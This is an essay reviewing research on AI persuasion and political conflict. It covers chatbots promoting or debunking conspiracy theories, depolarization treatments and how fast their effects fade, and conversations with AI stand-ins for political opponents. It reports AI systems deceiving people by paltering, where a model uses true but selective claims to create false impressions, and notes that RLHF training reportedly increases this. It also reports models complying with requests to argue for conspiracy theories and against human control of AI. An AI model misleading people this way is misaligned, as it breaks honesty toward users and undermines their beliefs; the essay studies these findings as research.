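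An AI that had to tell the truth still persuaded people of conspiracy theories. To find out why, the researchers had an AI system with web access score the factual claims from 0 (false) to 100 (true). The promoting AI's claims averaged about 77 in Study 2 and 90 in Study 3. By this measure, its claims in Study 3 were almost as accurate as the debunking AI's, which averaged 91.

However, it still misled people by *paltering*, which means using true statements to create a false impression. For example, a chatbot could tell someone who doubts the moon landing that NASA probably erased the original Apollo 11 data tapes and reused them. That is true, but it sounds damning if the chatbot leaves out that broadcasters around the world recorded the pictures as they came in.

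Paltering was not something the AI fell back on only when it couldn't lie. Most of the promoting AI's claims were accurate in all three studies. Even in Study 1, with safeguards removed and permission to make things up, only about a fifth of them scored below 40. Among the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 13.4 points in Study 1, 9.7 in Study 2 and 8.2 in Study 3. (These conversations may differ from the rest in other ways, such as the theory under discussion, so the figures don't isolate the effect of accuracy.)

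This kind of truth constraint applies to each claim separately, but paltering depends on which claims the AI selects and what it leaves out. Fact-checkers have the same problem, since they can't mark a true sentence as false. A stricter instruction might require the AI to leave the person with an accurate overall picture, but then the AI could hardly promote a false theory, and someone would have to judge whether the picture was accurate.

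Ordinary training may make this worse. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined language models for several kinds of indifference to truth, and found that paltering became more frequent and more harmful after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training models to give answers that people rate highly. Paltering can please raters because it sounds helpful and contains nothing false.

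### The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy

The truth constraint suggests that a conspiracy promoter loses a good deal of persuasive force when it has to be accurate. Do other persuaders lose as much? *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. This is the *Science* study in which the most persuasive settings made chatbots less accurate. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a conversation, and the researchers checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

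The researchers compared eight ways of instructing a chatbot, and telling it to provide facts and evidence made it the most persuasive. That instruction moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. But it also led the models to make many more claims, and more of those claims were wrong. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62 percent of its claims when told to provide facts, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

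Training had a similar effect. Hackenburg and colleagues built a second model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind, and had the chatbot choose the most promising of at least a dozen replies at every turn. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The researchers estimated that combining all the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points, with 30 percent of claims inaccurate. The averages across all the conditions they tested were 9.4 points and 16 percent.

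Most of the evidence suggests that lying doesn't make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive, though the test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Apparently, people respond to the quantity of information, and a model that has to produce a lot of it makes more mistakes. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy isn't inevitable, because training the open-source models to imitate earlier successful conversations raised their accuracy by almost 5 percentage points and left their persuasiveness about the same.

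This seems to contradict Study 3, where promotion became much weaker when the AI was no longer allowed to invent evidence. The likely reason is that the topics differ in how many true facts a chatbot can use. A chatbot arguing for or against a tax has plenty of real facts to choose from, so it gains little by making some up, while one arguing that NASA faked the moon landing soon runs out of real facts. If this is right, a truth constraint weakens a persuader most when the facts offer little support for its conclusion.

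Partisan hostility is probably closer to the tax case. Every large political party has members who have stolen money, beaten someone up or posted something vile, and an AI could fill a ten-minute conversation with accurate examples. It would mislead people about what the party's supporters are typically like without making any false claims. So a truth constraint probably protects people less well against partisan animosity than against moon-landing theories.

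### Models that refuse

Companies can also train a model to refuse to argue for conspiracy theories. In Study 4, each of 1,272 people talked to one of four more advanced models with their developers' standard safeguards: Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 Pro from Google, GPT-5.2 from OpenAI and Grok 4 from xAI. The models again had permission to invent evidence.

GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theory. It usually argued against it, and the people it was supposed to convince ended up about 14 points less convinced than when they started, roughly the same drop as an ordinary debunking dialogue produces. But refusal was uncommon. Across the models, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found no consistent advantage for debunking, so a more capable model was not necessarily honest.

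To decide whether an AI had really tried to persuade someone, the researchers used a method from *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), which introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval. This test measures whether a model tries to persuade when asked to argue for a harmful position, regardless of whether the attempt would succeed. It can therefore cover topics, such as recruitment for terrorism, on which no one could ethically try to persuade real people.

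Results on this test vary widely between companies. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) reported in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for plainly harmful acts. On conspiracy theories and on undermining human control of AI, the two models refused 15 to 20 percent of the time, up from roughly zero for earlier models. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including the most extreme ones, although its predecessor had attempted only 35 percent of those. Raising Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning setting from low to high reduced its compliance on the extreme topics from about 90 percent to about 25 percent. The other two models showed no such pattern and hardly ever attempted these topics at either setting.

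So refusal is feasible, but it depends on each company's choices and can disappear with the next release. It also does little to protect the public if a propagandist can get another model that complies. Many language models are free to download. After the training described above, one small enough to run on a laptop was at least as persuasive in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

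For premise 1, this means force per contact depends partly on the model. People can use any of the models to debunk a theory, but to promote one they have to avoid the models that refuse, which for now is more an inconvenience than a barrier.

### What the averages hide

Although the average changes were similar, 16 percent of people moved 40 points or more in the AI's direction after debunking, compared with 7 percent after promotion. If the average change is about 12 points in both cases, these large shifts account for at least 6.4 points of the debunking average (0.16 × 40) but perhaps only 2.8 points of the promotion average. More of the promotion average therefore came from small changes among a larger number of people.

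The limits of the scale might explain some of this difference. If participants tended to start above 50, debunking had more room for large shifts, because someone who starts at 70 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40. If the difference is real, it is good news, because someone who moves from 50 to 90 is much more likely to act on the theory than someone who moves from 50 to 62. But for a propagandist who reaches a million people, 7 percent is still 70,000 people.

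Debunking also did much more to change what people said they would post. In Study 4, participants imagined making a public social media post about their theory, wrote it, and rated how likely they would be to share it. They did this once before the conversation and once after it. Five language models, none of which knew what kind of conversation the person had been through, rated each post's stance from 0 (against the theory) to 100 (for it). The researchers combined the two ratings into one score:

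$$\text{sharing score} = (\text{stance} - 50) \times \frac{\text{likelihood of sharing}}{100}$$

A post scores 18 if its stance is 80 and its writer is 60 percent likely to share it. A post that nobody would share scores 0, however extreme it is.

Debunking moved this score strongly against the theories, while promotion had little effect. Some of the gap arose because some models refused to promote the theories. But even in conversations where the AI followed instructions, the score changed about three times as much after debunking as after promotion.

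This is the clearest asymmetry in the paper, and it is odd because belief moved about equally in both directions. People seem to need more than belief before they will publicly endorse a conspiracy theory. Perhaps they worry about looking foolish, which is less of a risk when posting that the theory is wrong. Debunking could therefore reach more people secondhand than its effect per contact suggests. But the posts were hypothetical, so no friends or followers saw them. The result also doesn't carry over easily to partisan attacks, because insulting the other party may improve a person's reputation with their own side.

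It is less comforting that people rated the promoting AI as more informative and more collaborative than the debunking AI, and that their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. An AI that supports a theory someone has just described will naturally seem more cooperative than one that disputes it. People gave these ratings before anyone told them that the AI had misled them, so the ratings don't conflict with how readily they accepted this afterward.

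### How much the correction can tell us

The researchers could not ethically leave people believing what the promoting AI had told them. After the final questions, each person read that the AI might have used false information and confirmed that they understood this. They then talked to another AI, which had the full transcript and was instructed to rebut each false claim. Afterwards, people typically believed the theory less than they had at the start.

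This is encouraging, but the conditions were almost ideal for correction. It came within minutes and reached everyone who had finished a dialogue promoting a conspiracy theory. The correcting AI had access to everything the first AI had written and even to its instructions. People had also just read that they had probably heard false claims, so some may have lowered their ratings because that was obviously the right answer. Outside an experiment, people who have talked to a dishonest chatbot usually don't know it, and nobody else has the transcript.

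The correction always came last, and whichever AI speaks last may have an advantage. To rule this out, a study would have to debunk a theory first and then promote it. The correction also removed the effect of promotion, so we don't know how much of that effect would have remained a month later. In the 2024 experiments, the effect of debunking lasted at least two months among believers. For AI persuasion on ordinary political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after a month. The effect of promoting a conspiracy theory might persist to a similar degree as in either case.

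People are unlikely to work out for themselves that an AI is misleading them, according to Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They had people answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI. In one experiment, the AI argued for the wrong answer in some participants' first four conversations, then tried in the fifth to talk them out of a correct answer they felt very sure about. It succeeded 21 percent of the time when participants had seen the right answer after each earlier conversation, and 48 percent of the time when they had not. The second rate was no lower than that of an AI that had been right every time before. People who discuss conspiracy theories or quarrel about politics are rarely shown the right answer afterwards.

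### People who have already made up their minds

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues deliberately studied people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. This makes the comparison fair, because their belief could rise or fall, but they may also be the people least able to tell a good argument from a bad one.

The quiz experiments support this suspicion. When people had little confidence in their first answer, the AI talked them into a false answer 82 percent of the time and into a true one 76 percent of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. In a later experiment, where people were about 90 percent confident on average, the AI succeeded 78 percent of the time with true answers and 63 percent with false ones, a difference that narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. Human persuaders in the same experiment did clearly better with true answers, succeeding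 65 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for false ones.

In all these cases, the persuader argued against the person's first answer. People who were confident and wrong therefore seem easier to persuade than people who were confident and right, presumably because those who were right knew something the false argument could not explain away. Jones and colleagues did not find this difference when the AI stated an answer without discussing it, so the difference appears to come from the arguments.

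If conspiracy theories work the same way, it should be easier to talk a committed believer out of a false theory than to talk a committed skeptic into one. Debunking dialogues did move believers by 12 to 17 points in the original experiments, but nobody has tested the part about skeptics. The first three studies by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also provide evidence against a simple rule, because people who were generally inclined to believe in conspiracies responded less to debunking, relative to promotion, than other people did. Propagandists would look for these people, who are also the ones debunkers most need to reach.

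### From conspiracy theories to hostility

Premise 1 is about conflict, but these experiments measured only belief. The best link between the two is Rabb and colleagues' study of antisemitic conspiracy theories, in which debunking made people who had viewed Jews unfavorably about 7 points warmer toward them. It is reasonable to guess that persuading people of an accusation against a group would make them colder toward it, but no experiment has tested this with an AI.

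The balance may be worse for hostility than for conspiracy theories. Inflamers have more true material to work with, so requiring the AI to be truthful would hold them back less. Much of what makes people hate each other also isn't a factual claim that an opponent can refute. But the AI in these experiments persuaded people through information, and it isn't clear that information produces hatred as well as it changes beliefs.

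Premise 1's wording, "at least as forceful", therefore holds in one situation, where an AI that is free to lie talks to undecided people and belief is measured immediately afterwards. In that situation, promoting and debunking conspiracy theories are about equally persuasive. The premise fails for conspiracy theories when the AI has to be truthful or refuses the task, and it may fail for people who already hold a well-founded opinion. For hostility, it remains a plausible extrapolation. Since the evidence shows only a tie even in the situation most favorable to the premise, anyone who believes that AI persuasion favors conflict has to show that the advantage comes from persistence, spread or cost.

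## How much depolarization treatments achieve and how long it lasts

If inflaming and calming messages are about equally strong, the kind whose effects last longer will have more effect overall. Premise 2 is that the effects of inflaming messages last at least as long as those of calming ones. Testing this requires knowing how quickly both effects fade, but researchers have only measured well how quickly people's dislike of their political opponents returns after something reduces it.

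A *depolarization treatment* is a short message, video, task or conversation meant to lower animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. Most of these treatments involve no AI, but many are short texts that a language model can write in seconds, so they give some idea of how much AI-written content could reduce conflict. The experiments also measure hostility itself, which the conspiracy experiments mostly did not.

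### The megastudy

Research teams usually test their own treatments on their own samples with their own questions, which makes it hard to tell which treatment works best. Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, avoided this problem by testing many treatments on the same population with the same outcome measures. They invited anyone to submit ideas, offering cash prizes and authorship, and received 252 treatments from 419 people in 17 countries. With help from a panel of 29 experts, they chose 25 and tested them on 32,059 Democrats and Republicans, with about a thousand people per treatment and about 5,600 in a control group.

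They measured animosity with a feeling thermometer and by giving each participant 50 cents to divide with a stranger who supported the other party. People in the control group gave away 17.6 cents on average, and the treatments raised this by 2.2 cents. The treatments that improved thermometer ratings most also tended to make people most generous, which is reassuring because people can claim to feel warmer without giving anything up.

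Of the 25 treatments, 23 lowered animosity. The average reduction was 5.0 points on a 100-point scale. American partisans' animosity rose by about 0.6 points a year between 1978 and 2016, so the average treatment undid roughly eight years of that rise for at least a few minutes.

The most effective treatment, at 10.5 points, was a beer commercial. As *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* describes it, six British people separately give their opinions on subjects such as feminism and climate change. They then work in pairs to assemble furniture, which turns out to be a bar. Each then watches a video of their partner's opinions, with which they strongly disagree, and chooses whether to leave or talk it over with a beer. All six stay. The commercial lasts less than four and a half minutes, and viewers can't tell that it is advertising beer.

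A text about the "exhausted majority" was almost as effective, lowering animosity by 10.2 points. Participants read that the news media create polarization to attract larger audiences, and that most Democrats and Republicans are tired of it. A text about the national identity that Americans of both parties share lowered animosity by 9.2 points, and a set of short videos in which people talked about what others might overlook about them lowered it by 9.0.

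The best treatments either showed people likable opponents or reminded them of an identity they shared with those opponents. Information about policy did less. One treatment, a simple chatbot, asked participants to guess where Democrats and Republicans stood on various issues, then told them how far apart the parties were. It lowered animosity by 3.3 points, less than a third as much as the beer commercial. The finding on conspiracy theories was nearly the reverse, since the AI was much less persuasive without facts. An AI that is good at changing beliefs may therefore need a different approach to change feelings.

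### Less animosity, same support for violence

The megastudy also measured two antidemocratic attitudes. Six treatments lowered support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept the results of a lost election, by up to 5.8 points. Five treatments lowered support for violence against the other party, by up to 2.8 points. Support for violence had less room to fall because it averaged only 10.8 out of 100 in the control group.

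Four treatments raised support for undemocratic practices, and three of those also lowered animosity. Those three included the text about the exhausted majority and a task that asked participants to write about an opponent they liked and respected. Voelkel and colleagues found that different political groups accounted for the increase in support under each treatment, so the four increases probably don't share a single explanation.

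One treatment raised support for violence by 2.3 points, although it was among the best at lowering support for undemocratic practices (by 4.7 points). It was a video that showed unrest and police repression in countries where democracy had collapsed, and ended with the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The increase came mainly from the most conservative Republicans, perhaps because many Republicans regard the events of January 6 as a legitimate protest.

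These misfires fit a broader pattern in which treatments' effects on animosity had almost no correlation (−0.02) with their effects on support for violence. If dislike of opponents were what makes people support violence, the treatments that reduced dislike most should also have reduced support for violence most. Forecasts by academics and practitioners who work on polarization implied a correlation of about 0.5.

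With only 25 treatments, the margin of error on that figure is about 0.4 in either direction. Few of the treatments changed support for violence much, and random error in such small effects also makes a real link harder to detect. There could be a weak link, but the data give little support for the strong link the experts expected.

This complicates the use of animosity as the main measure of conflict. A peace campaign could make millions of people warmer toward their opponents without making any of them less willing to excuse an attack. Likewise, inflamers could probably spread dislike without increasing support for violence. Offense-dominance may therefore differ between animosity and support for violence, and a ratio calculated for animosity is weak evidence about riots.

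Animosity can still do a country a good deal of harm without leading to violence. Treatments that reduced it more also tended to reduce people's willingness to vote for candidates of their own party who had violated democratic principles (a correlation of 0.56) and their opposition to cooperation between the parties (0.60).

The treatments that lowered support for violence mostly did so by correcting exaggerated beliefs about opponents or by showing politicians who endorsed democratic principles. *Uncommon and nonpartisan* found that Americans overestimate the other party's support for violating democratic norms, sometimes by a factor of four or five.

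Other researchers have found corrections less effective. Druckman (2023), in *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, found that corrections stopped working when people also received competing information. Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*, reviewed 67 statistical tests from 12 studies and judged the evidence for corrections weak. The megastudy is large enough to detect effects that a smaller experiment could miss, so corrections probably work in surveys where people see no competing information. Druckman's result is the better guide to their effect during an election campaign, when people hear competing messages.

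### Two weeks later

About two weeks after the experiment, Voelkel and colleagues surveyed 8,644 of the participants again. They retested ten of the treatments that had lowered animosity, including the seven strongest, and six still had a detectable effect. On average, 32 percent of the original reduction in animosity remained.

Only 7 percent of the effect on support for undemocratic practices remained. For support for violence, 53 percent remained, but the original effect was 2 points, and the remaining difference of about 1 point is hard to measure. Only one of the ten effects retested on these two outcomes was still significant.

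We can turn the figure for animosity into a half-life, the time an effect takes to shrink by half. Suppose that the effect decays exponentially, losing the same fraction of what is left each day. If 32 percent remains after 14 days, the half-life is

$$h = 14 \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1/0.32)} \approx 8.5 \text{ days}$$

At this rate, about 9 percent of the effect would remain after a month. More than a third of the effect of AI persuasion on political issues lasted that long in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and the effects of debunking dialogues were even more durable. Persuasion seems to wear off faster for feelings about opponents than for beliefs.

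The calculation uses only two measurements, one at the start and one after two weeks, which aren't enough to show whether the decline is exponential. The effect might drop sharply in the first few days and then level off, in which case more than 9 percent would remain after a month.

Conversations don't obviously do better than videos and texts. Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired Democrats with Republicans on video calls and asked them to describe their perfect day to each other. This lowered affective polarization by enough to reverse two decades of increase, but the effect had faded three months later. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) found that talking to an AI that represents a typical opponent also increases warmth, but most of the increase disappears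 within a week.

Adopting opponents' point of view may reduce polarization for longer if people have to work harder at it. *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025) had people either write or debate from their opponents' point of view. Both lowered affective polarization at first, but after two to six weeks only debating still had a detectable effect.

### What repeated doses would achieve

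A depolarization treatment whose effect fades quickly may still be useful, because a campaign can repeat its message, as beer advertisers do.

By the earlier formula for repeated messages, if each dose lowers animosity by 5 points and the effects add up, the total reduction levels off at $5/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of the effect that survives from one dose to the next. The middle column below uses the megastudy's decay rate. The right-hand column uses a faster rate from a larger review of treatments, with 75 percent of the effect gone after a week.

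| Time between doses | Total reduction if 32% survives two weeks | Total reduction if 25% survives one week |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 7.4 points | 5.3 points |
| One week | 11.5 points | 6.7 points |
| One day | 64 points | 28 points |

The effects in the bottom row are implausibly large, so something must be wrong with the assumption. Average animosity in the megastudy's control group was 68 points, and under this assumption a mediocre treatment given once a day would nearly eliminate it. Even at one dose a week, the reduction from the beer commercial would level off at 24 points, more than the rise in American partisan animosity between 1978 and 2016.

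In the larger review, *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025), political scientists Derek Holliday, Yphtach Lelkes and Sean Westwood tested whether effects add up. They first combined the results of 77 treatments from 25 published studies. The average effect was 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, close to the megastudy's 5.0, and it decayed within two weeks. The one-week figure in the table comes from *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*, an account of the study from Dartmouth, Westwood's university.

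The decay is faster than in the megastudy, whose follow-up mostly covered its strongest treatments. Voelkel and colleagues observed that larger effects were more likely to last, so the 8.5-day half-life may be too long for an average treatment.

The three researchers then ran two experiments. In the first, with 3,500 people, some participants received several treatments in one sitting. In the second, with more than 5,000 people, some received a treatment again later as a booster. Neither approach reduced animosity substantially more, or for substantially longer, than a single treatment did.

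The booster result is weaker evidence than the stacking result. If only a quarter of the effect survives a week, a second dose after a week would bring the total from 5.4 points to just 6.8 even if the effects added up perfectly, and an experiment could easily miss such a small gain. Within one sitting, the effect has no time to fade, so two average treatments should lower animosity by almost 11 points if their effects add up, and an experiment would be less likely to miss that gain.

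Turgut Keskintürk, commenting on the study in *Experiments Can't Reduce Partisan Animosity* (2025), suggests an explanation for its results. People's political attitudes tend to stay around a personal baseline that forms early in life. A treatment briefly brings certain considerations to mind, which changes how people answer the next few questions but doesn't change the baseline. If he is right, we shouldn't expect stacking treatments to work, because someone who has just been reminded that the other party contains decent people would gain little from a second reminder.

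Repetition may still prolong an effect without enlarging it. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* tested messages about climate change on 2,588 people over several weeks. A week later, 32 percent of the effect remained after one message and 83 percent after three. But three messages were no more persuasive overall than one, and the difference in durability had disappeared after eight weeks. If animosity works the same way, a peace campaign that never stopped could hold people's animosity 5 points below its usual level, but it couldn't keep lowering it.

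### Changing the surroundings instead

Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood conclude that treatments aimed at individuals cannot, on their own, reduce conflict across a whole society. Lasting change would probably require politicians to behave differently, and political and media systems to stop rewarding outrage with votes and viewers. They compare the average treatment effect with the recent rise in partisan animosity, which according to Dartmouth was 7 percent between the 2016 and 2020 elections. At that rate, the average treatment undoes about three years of polarization. Voelkel and colleagues calculated eight years, using the slower rise since 1978.

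Voelkel and colleagues ran the megastudy to find out which general strategies work, not to find a video that permanently depolarizes people after one viewing. They wanted the strategies to be used in settings with more influence than a survey, for instance in schools, political speeches and the ranking of social media feeds. They too think that lasting effects probably require structural or institutional change.

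The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether repeated exposure would help. The megastudy expresses hope that it would, while the booster experiment suggests that it might not. But the booster experiment tested a second treatment in a survey, which is a small change compared with seeing fewer insults in an app every day, so it is only weak evidence about the effect of daily exposure.

*Why Depolarization is Hard* presents genuine dialogue with opponents as the most effective tool available, with the main drawback that it is hard to scale. AI might be able to solve that problem if people can have something like a genuine dialogue with a machine.

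### Does hostility last longer?

The fading of calming effects is evidence that AI persuasion favors conflict only if inflaming effects fade more slowly. If both have a half-life of 8.5 days, persistence gives neither side an advantage, and both have to keep sending messages to maintain their effects. If inflaming effects had a half-life of 17 days, each inflaming message would have twice the total effect over its lifetime of a calming message that started out equally strong.

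The two usual explanations for why calming effects decay make different predictions about whether inflaming effects decay as fast. If people return to a personal baseline, as Keskintürk argues, they should also return to it after someone has made them angrier than usual, so both effects would fade at about the same rate.

The other explanation is that people return to the surroundings that made them hostile. Santoro and Broockman expected their effects to fade partly for this reason, and Westwood describes depolarization as working against an "unending tide" of rewarded outrage. On this view, hostile politicians and news wear away the effect of a calming message but might reinforce the effect of an inflaming one. Premise 2 would then be true. Druckman's finding that competing information cancels corrections fits this explanation, although it concerns antidemocratic attitudes rather than animosity.

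A theoretical argument also supports premise 2 at the level of whole societies. *The Structural Turn in Polarization Research* describes a formal model in which polarization that begins under economic stress continues after the stress has gone. If real societies behave like this, polarization could be much easier to start than to undo. But a model shows only what follows from its assumptions. The long rise in American animosity doesn't prove that polarization outlasts its causes either, since whatever caused it may still be operating.

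Very few studies have come close to the direct test, which would be to inflame people and survey them again later. In an experiment by Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, some participants talked to an AI chatbot that posed as a member of their own party and disagreed with them. They were then 2.3 points colder toward their own party than people whose chatbot had agreed with them. At least four weeks later, this coldness had disappeared, and so had the warmth that other participants had gained toward the opposing party.

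This shows that a negative effect can fade like a positive one. It doesn't establish which explanation is right, because a partisan environment would also push people back toward liking their own side. One result gives some support to premise 2. People who had talked to the disagreeing chatbot still saw their own party as 3.9 points further from them on the issue four weeks later, compared with 5.4 points at first. Those who had talked to an agreeable opponent initially saw the other party as 11.3 points closer, but that effect had vanished by then. The lasting effect was the only one of many polarization effects tested that persisted, so it could be a fluke.

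### Attempts to inflame that mostly failed

We can't learn from other studies how long hostility lasts, because their treatments produced little, if any. This matters for premise 2 because a treatment has to produce hostility before that hostility can last.

Changing what people believe about their opponents may not be enough to reduce animosity. Dias and colleagues altered 2,846 Americans' beliefs about the other party's demographics, policy views and support for undemocratic practices, and found no consistent effect on animosity. A propagandist might therefore mislead people about their opponents without making them more hostile, though the experiments don't establish this. In separate surveys of 9,810 people, the researchers also found that such beliefs fluctuate so much over a month that the fluctuations would probably swamp the effect of a correction. They would presumably swamp the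 effect of a lie too.

Hostile material from the other side has also had limited effects. In *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, people who read news from the opposite extreme did not become more negative toward the opposing party or ideology, though they did become colder toward people who disagreed with them on several issues, including immigration. In Santoro and Broockman's second study, some pairs of opponents had to discuss what they disliked about each other's parties. This removed the benefit of the conversation but did not leave people noticeably more hostile than those who didn't know they were talking to an opponent.

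Making people angry in general doesn't seem to be enough to polarize them either. *The (Null) Effects of Happiness on Affective Polarization* reports experiments with 2,220 people in the United States and Poland that induced anger and anxiety, neither of which changed affective polarization. These emotions were unrelated to the political groups people were rating, whereas an agitator would choose a more relevant reason for anger.

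Real events can be far more provocative than anything in a survey. Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood were running a large daily survey when a gunman tried to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. *The July 2024 Trump assassination attempt was followed by lower in-group support* (2024) reports that partisans became less supportive of violence by their own side, although many people had expected the attempt to set off more violence. Some politicians were calling for calm at the time while others were blaming their opponents, so this was not a clean test of inflammatory rhetoric.

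### The missing megastudy

The gap between the 5-point average for calming treatments and these near-zero results doesn't show that calming is stronger, because the treatments were chosen differently. The calming treatments were the 25 winners from 252 ideas submitted in a prize competition, and they were tested on 32,000 people. Nobody has held a similar competition for ways to make Americans hate each other, and no ethics board would allow researchers to test the winners on that scale. The hostile treatments in published studies are mostly mild ones that researchers could justify.

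Even studies that test both increasing and reducing hostility tend to use treatments of unequal strength. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), for example, one group saw 91 percent fewer hostile posts than usual, while another saw only 23 percent more.

The gap in the evidence is widest on how long hostility lasts, because researchers have to undo any hostility they cause. Propagandists don't have to, and they can test hostile messages for as long as they like without publishing the results. They might therefore know more effective ways to inflame people than any in the published research.

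Premise 2 is therefore unproven, and the fading of depolarization effects is only weak evidence for it. I would guess that inflaming and calming effects fade at similar rates in people whose surroundings are fairly neutral, and that inflaming effects last longer where politicians and media keep giving people new reasons to be angry.

Some people who want to inflame conflict may not need the effects of their messages to last. Someone who wants a riot after a disputed election can send messages the day before, and an effect with a half-life of 8.5 days easily lasts long enough. Peacemakers can prepare for election day too, but riots also follow police shootings and rumors, whose timing nobody can predict. To be ready for those, peacemakers have to keep animosity low all year.

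## AI conversations about political opponents

Talking with a political opponent can lower animosity, but few people want to do it, and someone has to arrange the conversation. An AI can play the opponent at any time. Talking with an AI would be an advance if it lowered animosity more than the fixed texts and videos in the megastudy did (5 points on average, 10.5 at best), or for longer.

*Synthetic contact* is a conversation with an AI that represents a typical member of the opposing group. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* reports five studies of it, with 3,960 American partisans in total.

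### A less frightening opponent

In the first study, 608 people chose repeatedly between three minutes of typed conversation about immigration with a supporter of the other party and some number of minutes reflecting on their own death. The researchers varied that number until each person was indifferent between the two. People had reason to choose carefully because they had to carry out their last choice. On average, those offered a human opponent would think about death for 9.65 minutes to avoid the conversation, compared with 5.06 minutes for those offered an AI.

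The medians were much closer, at 3.38 and 3.00 minutes, so the typical person disliked the two conversations about equally. The difference in averages comes mainly from a minority who would go to great lengths to avoid a human opponent. They may be the people ordinary dialogue programs never reach.

In the second study, 500 Democrats and Republicans spent ten minutes asking a chatbot that represented the other party about environmental policy. Their warmth toward the other party rose by 4.3 points. About half of them became warmer, and most of the rest didn't change. The study had no control group, so some of the increase may come from answering the same question twice or from wanting to please the researchers.

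Two randomized experiments found larger effects. In one, Democrats who had talked to a Republican chatbot rated Republicans at 29.2, compared with 17.0 among those who had argued with a chatbot about cats and dogs and 17.1 among those who had played Space Invaders. In the other, with 1,104 Democrats, a five-minute conversation raised warmth by 9.75 points (0.46 standard deviations) relative to the cats-and-dogs chat.

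An effect of about 10 points would make synthetic contact about as effective as the best fixed treatments. But both experiments recruited only Democrats, and the conversations were about the environment, a topic on which Democrats turned out to have a badly distorted picture of Republicans, so the result may not carry over to Republicans or to other topics.

The effect also faded quickly. A week later, the difference between the groups was 1.03 points (*d* = 0.05), too small to distinguish from zero. Even at the top of the margin of error, about 2.5 points, only a quarter of the effect would have remained. Because many people gave ratings near zero, the researchers also used an analysis better suited to such data and estimated that 21 percent remained. If the effect decays exponentially, these estimates imply a half-life of two to three days, so the effects of conversations with an AI opponent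 don't seem to last longer than those of videos and texts. When the researchers pooled two experiments, they did find a small lasting effect, mostly among the more extreme half of partisans. They had not planned that analysis in advance, but the result is worth following up because extreme partisans are the hardest to reach in other ways.

The remaining study measured behavior. After five minutes with either an opponent chatbot or the cats-and-dogs chatbot, 1,069 people chose between talking to a real supporter of the other party for three minutes and reflecting on death for three minutes. Sixty-seven percent of those who had talked to the opponent chatbot chose the real conversation, compared with 61 percent of the others. The difference is small, about one extra conversation for every seventeen people, but a chatbot that leads people to talk to a human opponent might be useful even if its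 effect on their feelings is gone by the following week.

### Exaggerated beliefs and exaggerating chatbots

The researchers think synthetic contact works mainly by correcting exaggerated beliefs about the other side. In the second study, people rated their agreement with six statements about buying environmentally friendly products, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and guessed how a typical supporter of the other party would answer. The researchers also worked out how each chatbot would answer.

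| | Actual average | Other party's average guess | Chatbot's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 3.73 | 2.16 | 3.08 |
| Democrats | 4.15 | 3.96 | 4.58 |

Democrats thought the average Republican opposed green products, when the average Republican mildly favored them. The Republican chatbot also understated Republican support, but only by about 0.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the Democrats. A Democrat who fully believed the chatbot would therefore have ended up with a more accurate view of Republicans.

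Even the Democratic chatbot in the second row helped a little, since the typical individual guess was off by 0.70 points before the conversation and 0.54 after it. The row looks worse because the Republicans' average guess was closer to the truth than the chatbot was. But some Republicans guessed far too high and others far too low, and much of that error cancels out in the average.

A chatbot that exaggerates can still correct people if it exaggerates less than they do, but by the same reasoning, one that exaggerates more should make their beliefs less accurate. The Democratic chatbot exaggerated more than Republicans whose own guesses were nearly right, but none of the studies made a chatbot extreme on purpose. Someone could easily do so by instructing the AI to represent the kind of Republican that Democrats fear and keeping everything else the same.

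Some evidence supports the belief-correction account. In another language model's ratings of all 4,012 conversations, the opponent chatbots differed from the cats-and-dogs chatbots mostly by contradicting stereotypes. The differences in friendliness and empathy were smaller and less consistent. Democrats whose beliefs became more accurate also tended to become warmer toward their political opponents.

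There was no such relationship among Republicans, yet they still became about 3.5 points warmer. Dias and colleagues also changed people's beliefs about opponents without reducing animosity. So correcting beliefs probably explains part of the warming among Democrats and little or none of it among Republicans.

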